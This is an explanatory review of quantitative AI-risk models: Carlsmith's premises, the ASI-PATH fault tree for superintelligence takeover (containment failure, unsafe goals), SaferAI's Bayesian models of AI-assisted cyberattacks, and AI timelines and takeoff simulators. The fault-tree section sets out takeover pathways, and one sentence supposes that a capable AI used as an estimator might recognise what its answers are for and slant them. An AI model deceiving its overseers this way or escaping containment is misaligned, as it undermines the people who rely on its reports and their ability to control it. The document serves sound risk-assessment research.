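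*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes the opposite complaint to Yudkowsky's, that an author can make an event look likely by dividing it into many ways it could happen and slightly overestimating each. If twenty scenarios each have a true probability of 0.5% and the author enters 2% because smaller numbers feel overconfident, the total risk rises from 10% to 40%. Requiring the probabilities of all outcomes, including good ones, to add up to 100% limits this error, as long as the author describes the good outcomes in as much detail as the bad ones.

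A list of scenarios is also awkward to update. Wildeford gave a 22% chance that nobody develops very capable AI this century. A reader who thinks it should be 10% has to move twelve percentage points to other scenarios. Spreading them in proportion raises the catastrophe total to about 29%, while giving them all to rogue AI raises it to about 37%. In Carlsmith's model, a reader who raises the probability of the first premise doesn't face this choice, because the conditional probabilities of the other premises stay the same.

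Scenarios are more useful for choosing what to do. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) keeps them separate because a measure that prevents one can make another more likely. Restricting the most capable models to governments and trusted organisations may help against misuse, but it could also concentrate power. A policy might take three points off Wildeford's 13% and add two to the 4%. The total would fall by only one point, which would hide the size of both changes.

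### Weighing a detailed model against broader comparisons

All these structures describe how a catastrophe might come about, so none of them has a place for the general distrust of long, abstract arguments that seemed to divide superforecasters from specialists. The 2023 Analytica model makes room for it by combining Carlsmith's premises with a judgement based on five broader comparisons, which forecasters call reference classes or the outside view:

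- New species. Humans displaced other animals largely through intelligence, so a more intelligent kind of AI might displace humans.
- Past warnings of extinction. Many sounded well argued and proved wrong, sometimes because their authors underestimated how hard people would work to prevent the disaster.
- Claims that one century is uniquely important. Most centuries can't be, although rapid economic growth may make this one unusual.
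- Past attempts to predict the distant future, especially those that relied on abstract concepts and got no feedback from events.
- Predictions that a technology would transform society, which have often exaggerated its effects.

The five comparisons are meant to guide the reader's thinking and have no inputs. The reader enters numbers for only two outside-view approaches, from 0 (the considerations imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe), and then weights each approach. In a final setting, the reader chooses how much weight to give the detailed model relative to the outside view, whose weight is fixed at 1. Entering 3 gives the detailed model three times as much weight.

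This last setting can matter more than any premise. Suppose the six premises give 5% and the outside view gives 1%. A simple weighted average is 4% if the premises get three times the weight of the outside view, and 3% if the weights are equal. If a reader takes the comparison with a new species seriously and enters 40% for both outside-view approaches, those averages become about 14% and 22.5%. Participants in the workshop recommended equal weights, partly because investors in financial markets didn't seem to expect AI to transform the economy soon and partly because few outsiders had examined the arguments about alignment closely.

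Those are reasons to move the weight in one direction, but they don't explain why it should be 1 rather than 2 or 0.5. A weather service can weight two forecasting models by their track records, but nobody has a record of how often six-premise arguments about human extinction are right, or a set of past cases in which one intelligent species built another. The reader must also judge which comparisons to use and what two numbers to draw from them. Past warnings of extinction could suggest a risk near zero, while the history of other species after humans arrived could suggest a very high one.

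A reader can also count the same doubt twice when she sets the weights. If she distrusts abstract arguments, she may already have lowered her probability for alignment difficulty. Giving the detailed model little weight then lowers the total again because of the same distrust. The team called its method of combining the two views simplistic and hoped that others would improve on it. Even so, the weight makes an important part of the disagreement visible, because two people who agree on all six premises may still give the detailed model very different weights, such as 10 and 0.1.

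## Causal diagrams and Bayesian networks filled in by experts

The Analytica version of Carlsmith's argument started from premises that already had probabilities. Other modellers first diagram how events and conditions could cause one another and lead to a disaster, and then look for numbers, though some never added any.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

The drawing method comes from engineering. In a fault tree, an engineer writes an accident at the top and works down through the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means everything below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of this method to estimate the probability of a disaster.

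Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. Their model, ASI-PATH, covers one kind of scenario. People build a "seed" AI that can improve itself, and it becomes far more intelligent than humans, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and causes a catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

1. Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
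2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on its goals.

The first three conditions give the AI its power and the last three make it dangerous. The top level of ASI-PATH is therefore conjunctive (every condition must hold), as in Carlsmith's model five years later.

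Barrett and Baum's diagrams also include five kinds of intervention that could reduce the risk: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and using AI systems to restrain one another. Placing each intervention beside the events it affects makes side effects easier to notice. For example, enhanced humans might keep up with the AI, which would help contain it, but they might also build an unsafe AI themselves.

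In their model, Barrett and Baum assumed that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe. Carlsmith gave a 95% probability to the premise that it would be, so the two models would count some of the same futures differently.

ASI-PATH contains no probabilities, only conditions that are true or false, because Barrett and Baum thought many of the values were highly uncertain and would need a lot of research. They still expected the diagrams to be useful, for instance in choosing which early events to monitor. A reader can follow the printed diagrams by hand but has to supply every probability to get an estimate.

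### Mapping a whole debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, tried to map everything that people disagree about instead of a single scenario. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), built on a diagram in which Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had laid out the main disagreements. The team added a long literature review and conversations with experts. The resulting map has several connected parts:

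- what analogies and general beliefs about AI suggest
- which technologies could lead to high-level machine intelligence
- how its abilities would then grow, including whether it would improve itself, whether progress would come in jumps, and whether the intelligence might be spread across many systems that aren't agents
- whether machine-learning systems will come to pursue objectives of their own, a possibility that researchers call mesa-optimisation
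- how much different kinds of safety research would help
- how people could lose control, or an AI could take over

The team put the map into software that could store probabilities, so that users could later explore it with numbers or use it for planning. Finding those probabilities is much harder, and the project's 2023 model, which readers can run in a browser, has numbers only for Carlsmith's six premises and the outside view, not for the whole 2022 map.

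The number of probabilities grows quickly in a map like this. If a yes-or-no event has three yes-or-no causes, someone has to estimate its probability for each of the eight possible combinations of causes. With ten causes, there are 1,024 combinations.

Drawing the diagrams is also slow, and a later project, AMTAIR, aimed to have language models extract them from texts. Even a perfect extraction would often lack probabilities. Soares's list of about sixteen requirements for survival gives none, so any probabilities in a diagram made from it would have to come from the language model or an expert.

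### How a Bayesian network computes

A Bayesian network is a causal diagram with the probabilities filled in. Suppose that criminals make 10 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack, that 5% of them succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50 million (all the numbers are invented). The expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × $50 million, or $25 million a year. If help from AI raises the success rate to 8%, the expected loss rises to $40 million.

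In the network, an arrow runs from "the attacker has AI help" to "the attack succeeds". The second node has a table with two rows, 8% with help and 5% without. If 60% of attempts have AI help, the overall success rate is

0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.068,

and the expected loss is $34 million.

The same table also works in the other direction. An investigator learns that an attack succeeded but not how. The probability that the attacker had AI help is now

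(0.6 × 0.08) ÷ 0.068 = 71%,

up from 60%. The program makes this update automatically when a user tells it that an event has happened. This is the main thing a Bayesian network offers that an ordinary chain of multiplied premises does not.

A modeller can also split an event into steps. Say that an attack succeeds only if the criminals get into a company's network, which they do 20% of the time, and then take over its important machines, which they do in 25% of the cases where they got in. The product is the original 5%. If AI raises the first figure to 32% and leaves the second alone, the product is 8%. Without AI, the criminals are more likely to fail at getting in (80%) than at taking over the machines once inside (75%). With AI, the failure rate for getting in drops to 68%, so taking over the machines becomes the harder step. A company that knew only the two totals would not know this.

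### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit based in Paris, uses networks like this to estimate the harm that AI could help criminals and hostile states to do. AI companies usually test what a system can do and add safeguards when it passes some level of ability. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, objected that such tests don't measure harm, so nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it. They proposed six steps:

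1. Choose the scenarios. In cybersecurity, the possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack came to 560. The team favours combinations that are realistic, have happened before and are likely to change with AI.
2. Split each scenario into measurable factors. These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
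3. Estimate every factor for a world without AI, using incident records and case studies. An expert then reviews the values.
4. Choose a benchmark, which is a standard set of test tasks for AI systems, to go with each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change if AI could reliably solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a probability that the truth lies between them. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them.
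6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

To check the third step, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities that it sent to one reviewer. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, though it comes from a single expert in a field with plenty of data.

The simulation in the last step uses ranges as well as best guesses. For a factor with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attempts, the program fits a curve with a lowest value *a*, a most likely value *m* and a highest value *b*, and a mean of (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6. If an expert's answers produce a curve from 5 to 45 attempts that peaks at 10, the mean is 15. In the invented case, this raises the expected loss without AI from $25 million to $37.5 million, although the best guess is still 10 attempts.

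The program also picks one expert for each run and takes all the factors from that expert's answers. Unlike Froolow's simulation, it therefore doesn't mix optimists' and pessimists' answers. But it still draws that expert's factors independently, so it doesn't account for the possibility that she underestimates AI at every step for the same reason.

The simulation's results are easy to misread because the runs reflect the experts' uncertainty about the inputs but leave out luck. With the inputs fixed at 10 attempts a year, a 5% chance of success per attempt and a $50 million loss per successful attack, every run would give a loss of exactly $25 million, yet about 60% of real years would pass without a successful attack. A result such as "90% confident that the expected loss exceeds $1 billion" is therefore about the average loss per year, and the loss in any particular year could be far lower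 or far higher.

### Nine models of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) was the first full application. It contains nine models of attacks, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Within each of two pairs, the models differ only in the size of the victim, to test whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. The steps in each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do.

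The team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Neither tests whether an AI can trick people, although some of the attacks depend on that. For those steps, the experts had to guess an AI's skill at deception from its skill at technical puzzles.

Nine of the 43 human experts the team approached worked through one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. The scenario has ten factors, and the team picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make. The experts gave ranges and reasons for their estimates and revised them after the discussion. According to SaferAI's summary, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, estimating this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

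A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the estimates for the other eight scenarios. The team gave it five personas with different backgrounds in cybersecurity, and one human expert looked through its answers for implausible values.

Both the human experts and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. In some comparisons, the experts' estimate of how much AI increases the total risk was more than ten times the language model's.

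Nobody knows whether the language model's estimates or the human experts' are closer to the truth, and both made odd mistakes. The language model sometimes estimated less harm from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though it was told that such an AI could also solve the easier ones. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the figure for a world without AI. Another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

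The human experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert who judges it well might give a wider range when their answer is far from everyone else's. For each expert, the team calculated the correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group, where 1 would mean that the range always widened with distance. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. The team noted that agreeing with the group doesn't make an expert accurate, because the whole group could be wrong.

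In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. A hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks raised it significantly further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Each of the four kinds of factor contributed to the increase in some scenarios. Most of these results depend on the language model's estimates, which may well be too low. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers for decisions.

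The results for individual steps are more interesting. In the ransomware scenario, attackers without AI found it harder to gain extra privileges on a machine than to move from one machine to another. With the AI of late 2025, moving between machines became the harder step, much as in the invented case above. A company could use a finding like this to decide which defences to strengthen, even if the dollar total were badly wrong.

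In the humans' results, a minority of simulated runs had such enormous losses that the mean increase in risk lay above the middle half of the results. The charts of yearly damage in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* show medians, which those runs hardly affect. An insurer or regulator who wanted to know the average cost would need the mean, which could be several times higher.

SaferAI has published much of this work. The report's appendices set out the ransomware model and its inputs, and the summary links to the code for the language-model estimators. SaferAI also promised to release all nine models, with their estimates, "in the coming months". A reader who has only the reports can follow the ransomware model but has to rebuild the simulation to run it.

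### Asking about the steps or asking about the total

A commenter on SaferAI's summary doubted that this method was better than describing an AI system to cybersecurity experts in detail and asking them to estimate the yearly damage. He thought benchmark scores revealed little about the likely effect of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released in 2026. He also worried that the multiplication leaves out how attackers and defenders react. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and companies that lose too much money will improve their defences.

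In the invented case, if a success rate of 8% attracts enough new criminals to raise the number of attempts to 15, the expected loss is $60 million instead of $40 million. If companies then respond and bring the success rate down to 4%, the expected loss falls to $30 million. SaferAI's experts estimate AI's effect on the number of attackers separately from its effect on success, and the models assume that defences stay as they are.

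SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. A model built from narrow questions also shows where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. SaferAI cited older research that supports breaking questions up, but conceded that multiplying the answers together might cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions.

The commenter didn't accept agreement as an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the structure, which SaferAI chose. This seems right, and asking the same experts for both the narrow estimates and the total would be a fairly easy way to find out how often it happens. Froolow's survey did this, and multiplying the respondents' narrow estimates gave about a tenth of the risk they stated directly. SaferAI agreed that a comparison would be interesting.

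### Setting thresholds and searching for hazards

Several AI companies have promised to act when their systems become too dangerous, but few have said in numbers how dangerous that is. Microsoft's framework, for example, refers to "meaningful uplift" for attackers with little skill, and two careful people could easily disagree about whether a system provides it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to turn such phrases into probabilities. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in January.

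Checking a risk against a threshold requires a different output from the one SaferAI emphasises. Suppose a regulator wants no more than a 2% chance that a certain kind of attack causes losses above $100 million in a year. In the invented case, losses that large require at least three successes in ten attempts. AI help raises the success rate from 5% to 8%, which increases the expected loss by 60%. If the attempts are independent, it also more than triples the chance of losses above $100 million, from 1.2% to 4.0%, which exceeds the regulator's limit.

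SaferAI models one kind of attack step by step. The Berkeley network is meant to represent the wider situation, including defences, and to combine evidence from benchmarks, simulated attacks and real incidents. When a user enters new evidence, the probabilities change, as they did for the investigator above. The January paper presents a method for building such networks, with phishing as its example, rather than a finished calculator or a single definitive threshold.

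In September, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) described some limits of this approach in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop, but in real life better attacks lead to better defences, which lead attackers to change their methods. A modeller can represent this feedback by adding a separate copy of each node for every month or year, but then somebody has to estimate many more probabilities.

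Both approaches begin with attacks that somebody already has in mind. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, tries to make the search for dangers more systematic. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a list of a system's features in four groups: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, the access and tools it has, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each feature could cause harm, either because the system is good at something or because it is bad at it. They then trace possible paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, and produce a report card with estimates for each group.

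For the likelihood of a scenario, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short formula, which Murray and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Assessors place the likelihood in a broad band and combine it with a level of severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, which suits an assessor who has little evidence. But a band from 1% to 10% would contain both the 5% and the 8% of the invented case, so the result would not show the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues also warned that such a systematic search can turn up an overwhelming number of scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues published a procedure, and its users have to supply the system, the scenarios and the estimates.

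### What practitioners have not solved

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Its authors include people behind SaferAI's method, the Berkeley proposal and Wisakanto's framework, so it isn't an outside review, but they are frank about what doesn't work. These problems matter in practice because the European Union's Code of Practice calls for developers of the most advanced AI to model its risks with "state of the art" methods, and there is no agreement on what those are.

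Inputs tend to move together, and this is one of the hardest things to model. An AI that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others, yet most modellers treat the stages as independent. Each pair of inputs could have its own correlation, and there are 10 pairs among five inputs and 45 among ten. Experts would have to guess most of these correlations, and poor guesses could add more uncertainty than they remove. Several participants doubted that detailed models were worth building with the data now available.

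Nobody has a rule for deciding when a set of scenarios is complete enough. Any harm outside the chosen scenarios counts as zero, so the total may be better understood as a minimum. It can help a company choose between two defences, but it can't show that a system is safe, because the danger might lie in a scenario that nobody modelled.

The data also have problems. AI systems eventually solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, and then their scores no longer distinguish them. Databases of security flaws usually don't record whether AI played a part. SaferAI could estimate its baseline, a world without AI, largely from data collected before 2024, but as more attackers use AI, there will be fewer recent attacks without it to count. Researchers may then have to run trials that give only some participants access to AI. Such trials could also check individual inputs of a model.

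Using language models as experts would save a great deal of money, and many participants wanted to know whether it works. They also found it somewhat circular to ask an AI system to estimate the danger from AI systems. A more capable system might recognise what its answers were for and slant them. Policymakers might reject the results even if they were as accurate as a human expert's.

The most uncomfortable question about models that readers can run is how much to publish. A good model of an attack shows where attackers usually fail and what would help them, so it is useful to both defenders and attackers. Workshop participants favoured sharing the general findings widely and keeping detailed scenarios and inputs for trusted technical bodies. That would protect the sensitive parts, but most readers could no longer rerun the calculation or find the input they disagree with. SaferAI says it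 publishes its numbers partly to allow that kind of disagreement. Carlsmith's six premises don't raise this problem because they are too general to help anyone carry out an attack.

The models also need to be kept up to date. The workshop's participants mostly thought that revisions should follow events, such as the release of a much more capable AI or the discovery of a new kind of attack, instead of a fixed calendar. Modellers can prepare by recording the assumption behind each input, the evidence for it and how confident they are in it. But the participants worried that there were too few people and too little money for this work.

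### Yearly losses and existential catastrophe

None of SaferAI's cyber results can be converted into a p(doom), because they estimate recurring annual losses in dollars, while Carlsmith estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe, which can happen only once. If losses in the invented case turned out to be $50 million a year instead of $25 million, companies could see this in their records and correct the model, but nobody would be left to correct an estimate after an existential catastrophe.

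Very different dangers can also have the same expected loss. A 1-in-10,000 chance each year of losing $250 billion has an expected loss of $25 million, the same as the invented attacks. A country could easily absorb the usual losses from those attacks, but a $250 billion loss would be a national emergency. It isn't clear what dollar figure to put on human extinction. Murray and colleagues warned that their method probably underestimates the total where extreme losses are possible, and recommended modelling extreme losses separately.

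The method is also hard to apply to an AI that escapes human control. SaferAI first estimates the harm without AI and then how much AI adds, but in this case there is no harm without AI to start from. There is no agreed catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks, and no set of past cases. SaferAI plans to work on loss of control after applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In its reply to the commenter, it described its approach to loss of control as very different and more qualitative.

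## Simulators of when powerful AI arrives

The existential risk from AI may depend on when somebody builds a dangerous system, but the two-premise model used earlier has only a single chance, 0.5, that one exists by 2050. A fuller model treats each possible arrival date separately:

P(catastrophe by 2050) = the sum, over arrival dates, of P(arrival then) × P(catastrophe by 2050 | arrival then).

Here is an example with three possible dates and invented numbers. The risk is higher for early dates because researchers would have had less time to prepare.

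| Arrival | Probability | Risk by 2050 if it arrives then | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 2035 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 2045 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Not by 2050 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1** | | **0.17** |

Suppose fast progress in AI leads a reader to change the probabilities to 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1. The total rises from 17% to 21.5%. With only two premises, she would have raised the chance of arrival from 0.8 to 0.9, left the average risk after arrival at about 0.21, and got 19%. The two-premise result is lower because it doesn't account for earlier arrival being more dangerous.

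Timelines models supply the probabilities in the second column. The risks in the third have to come from somewhere else.

### Cotra's notebook and Davidson's playground

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report in 2020 on when powerful AI might arrive, with a notebook that ran its calculation. She used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate for when a developer could afford that much computation was 2050. Readers could change the amount of computation required, the growth in spending, the price of hardware and the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computation needed.

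The last three multiply together. To use invented numbers again, if each year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation and algorithms become twice as efficient, the total grows 5.6-fold a year. A system that needs a million times today's total would then be about eight years away, and one that needs a billion times today's total would be about twelve. An error of a factor of 1,000 in the requirement, which is quite possible when the estimate is based on a brain, moves the date by only four years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, later built an interactive model with the same four components and described Cotra's work as the most similar to its own.

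Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added a feedback loop in 2023. In his Full Takeoff Model, AI gradually takes over the tasks involved in AI research, which speeds up the research, which leads to better AI. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from automating some of this work to far surpassing humans. One of his main inputs was the gap between the computation needed to automate 20% of the tasks and that needed to automate all of them, with a small gap leading to a fast takeoff.

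Epoch coded Davidson's model and put it on a public website. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, readers could enter their own parameters in a "playground" and see the effect in graphs and tables. Other pages explained the equations, summarised a Monte Carlo simulation with 10,000 samples, and ranked the parameters by importance, though Epoch called the ranking superficial. With Davidson's settings, the model gave a date of 2040 for artificial general intelligence. Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

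Epoch's later model, GATE, covers the whole economy, including how much people would choose to invest in AI. Its median settings give an arrival date of 2034. But Epoch AI (2026) said it still needed to calibrate GATE with real-world data before the model could produce realistic predictions, so that date deserves little weight.

### Stage one of the AI Futures Model: coding

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who gave two of the three highest totals among Carlsmith's reviewers, now forecast arrival dates at the AI Futures Project. In December 2025 the group put a new simulator online, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explained how it works. Like Davidson's model, it measures progress in effective compute:

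effective compute = training compute × software efficiency.

The simulator follows the leading AI company through time. Better AI speeds up the company's research, the research raises software efficiency, and higher efficiency makes the AI better still. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of computation, so a tenfold gain counts the same as ten times the chips.

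The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace the company's entire coding staff. To work out how capable that AI must be, the December model extended a trend measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. If the horizon is *H* now, an Automated Coder needs *H\**, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the wait is

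*d* × log₂(*H\** ÷ *H*).

A horizon of one hour that doubles every five months reaches a requirement of 2,000 hours (roughly a working year) after 11 doublings, or about 55 months.

The simulator corrects this simple extrapolation in several ways. It lets the growth in chips and staff slow down, and it lets AI speed up the research. It also allows each doubling to be easier than the last. The authors' reasoning is that an AI which beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI will ever exist, the trend has to reach infinity in a finite time. Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The same 11 doublings then take about 34 months instead of 55, and infinitely many take 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months. (The simulator applies this to effective compute rather than to months, but the principle is the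 same.)

Once the model has the capability level of an Automated Coder, it fits a curve showing what share of coding tasks AI can do at each level below that. It then works out how much faster research goes. METR (2026) used a simple economic formula for a related problem, and described it as similar to the AI Futures Project's assumption about labour and computing power. If AI makes coding *M* times faster, coding takes up a share *β* of researchers' time, and nothing else speeds up, research goes

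*U* = *M*^*β*

times faster. With *β* at one half, coding that is eight times faster makes research only 2.8 times faster. In the AI Futures Model, more coding also helps less and less as the company runs short of computing power for its experiments.

Finally, new ideas get harder to find. Growth economists often write this as

growth rate of *S* = *k* × *R* ÷ *S*^*h*,

where *S* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and *k* and *h* are constants. If *h* is zero, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate for good, which the group says its AI 2027 timelines model had wrongly assumed. If *h* is positive, the growth rate doubles at first and then drifts back, because the easier discoveries are used up sooner.

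### Research taste and the intelligence explosion

The second stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all of the company's AI research and makes its human researchers obsolete. To do this, the AI must be good at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, a skill the authors call research taste.

Lifland's median estimate in December was that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much from each experiment as a median researcher. The model extends this ratio beyond the human range. If the top researcher is three standard deviations above the median, an AI nine standard deviations above it would get 3.7³, or about 51 times as much. One reader said they had no idea whether anybody could find ideas 50 times better. A co-author replied that the model has a limit on research taste, which eventually slows the growth, and that an exponential is usually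 a good approximation around the human range. But the model's third stage goes far beyond that range.

That stage runs from the Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that, at virtually every cognitive task, is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above the median professional. How fast AI gets there depends largely on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years, compared with 26 years if each takes 1.2 times as long.

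With Lifland's inputs, the median ratio is 1.2 when better taste is the only source of progress. In 38% of simulations the ratio is below 1, so progress keeps accelerating, and in 17% it is below 0.7. The full simulator also includes growing computing power and better coding, so takeoff is faster than you would expect from these ratios alone.

In these simulations, an early arrival tends to come with a fast takeoff. Among the runs that automate coding to a superhuman standard in 2027, 35% have a ratio below 0.7, about twice the overall share. This connection is a good reason to assign a higher risk to early dates, but a risk modeller who copies only the arrival dates loses it. Kokotajlo isn't sure the connection is real, because if AI arrives late, companies will have built up a huge stock of chips, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

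### What the authors measured and what they guessed

The authors warn that only some inputs are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The time-horizon trend comes from METR's tests. Lifland told Epoch AI that the recent rate of software progress came from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines an AI's scores on several benchmarks into one number. No one has directly measured how quickly research taste improves, so the authors looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

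The time horizon an Automated Coder needs is a very uncertain guess. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, but that is only about ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow from one month to a hundred years in less than three and a half years.

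The shape of the trend can matter more. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model's date for the Automated Coder was 2029. When he replaced the accelerating trend with a plain exponential and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, in line with recent data, it moved back to 2030. Most of the gap between 2029 and 2034 therefore depends on whether doublings get easier and which stretch of METR's data the forecaster extends.

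The web page has five main sliders for the inputs that most influence arrival and takeoff, according to the authors' sensitivity analysis, which one of them calls basic. Readers can also open a longer list of advanced parameters and simplify the model's structure by using checkboxes to switch off some features.

### Why the authors don't simply adopt the output

With Lifland's inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own forecast was mid-2032. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He made these changes mainly because the model might contain unnoticed mistakes, and because a shortage of training data could slow progress in ways the model doesn't represent. He had also replaced the December 2028 date from the group's previous model with his own forecast of 2030, and by late 2025 he thought his date looked more accurate.

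Kokotajlo intuitively expected the Automated Coder within five years. He mostly deferred to the model, which had led him to expect a later date than he otherwise would, and then added a year out of caution, moving his median from 2029 to 2030. He also gave a 6% chance that there would still be no artificial general intelligence in 2050. He mentioned having private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates, but readers cannot assess that information.

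For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. He raised the chance that superintelligence follows an Automated Coder in under three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI that improves chip design and manufacturing. A reader who changes the sliders gets a result without these corrections and has to decide how far to trust it.

### Readers who found it too much

After the release, one reader complained that the number of parameters was overwhelming, and that using the model meant trusting both the people who had estimated them and their choice of model structure. One author agreed that there were many parameters and pointed to the five sliders, the checkboxes and the sensitivity analysis. He also asked whether a large table of every equation and symbol would help.

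This helps readers know where to start, but it doesn't help them much with choosing values for parameters few people have ever thought about, such as the rate at which AI's research taste improves. A smaller model would probably help more. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the near-full automation of AI research.

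The same reader questioned whether a time horizon could show how much coding work AI had automated. The author replied that the model used the horizon only to set the capability level of an Automated Coder, and that other methods could also set it. He would have liked to include some, but the team ran out of time before the launch.

### April 2026: the same model with new inputs

The first revision changed the inputs and kept the structure. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. (These starting dates are slightly earlier than the 2030 and mid-2032 in the December post.)

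METR had released a new version of its tests, and several new AI systems had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first change follows from public measurements, while the second reflects one man's impression of Opus 4.6. By the simple formula, the second change saves about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate. Because the authors listed both changes, a reader who accepts the new data but isn't impressed by Opus 4.6 can keep the old requirement and rerun the model.

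### August 2026: two more ways to set the target

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough. By August they had added the two alternative methods they wanted, and each author chose how much weight to give each method.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* today, an Automated Coder corresponds to *A*, and uplift minus 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait is

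*d* × log₂((*A* − 1) ÷ (*U* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The table starts from mid-August 2026 and replaces one median at a time with another value from the post.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
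| Uplift today is 1.04 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

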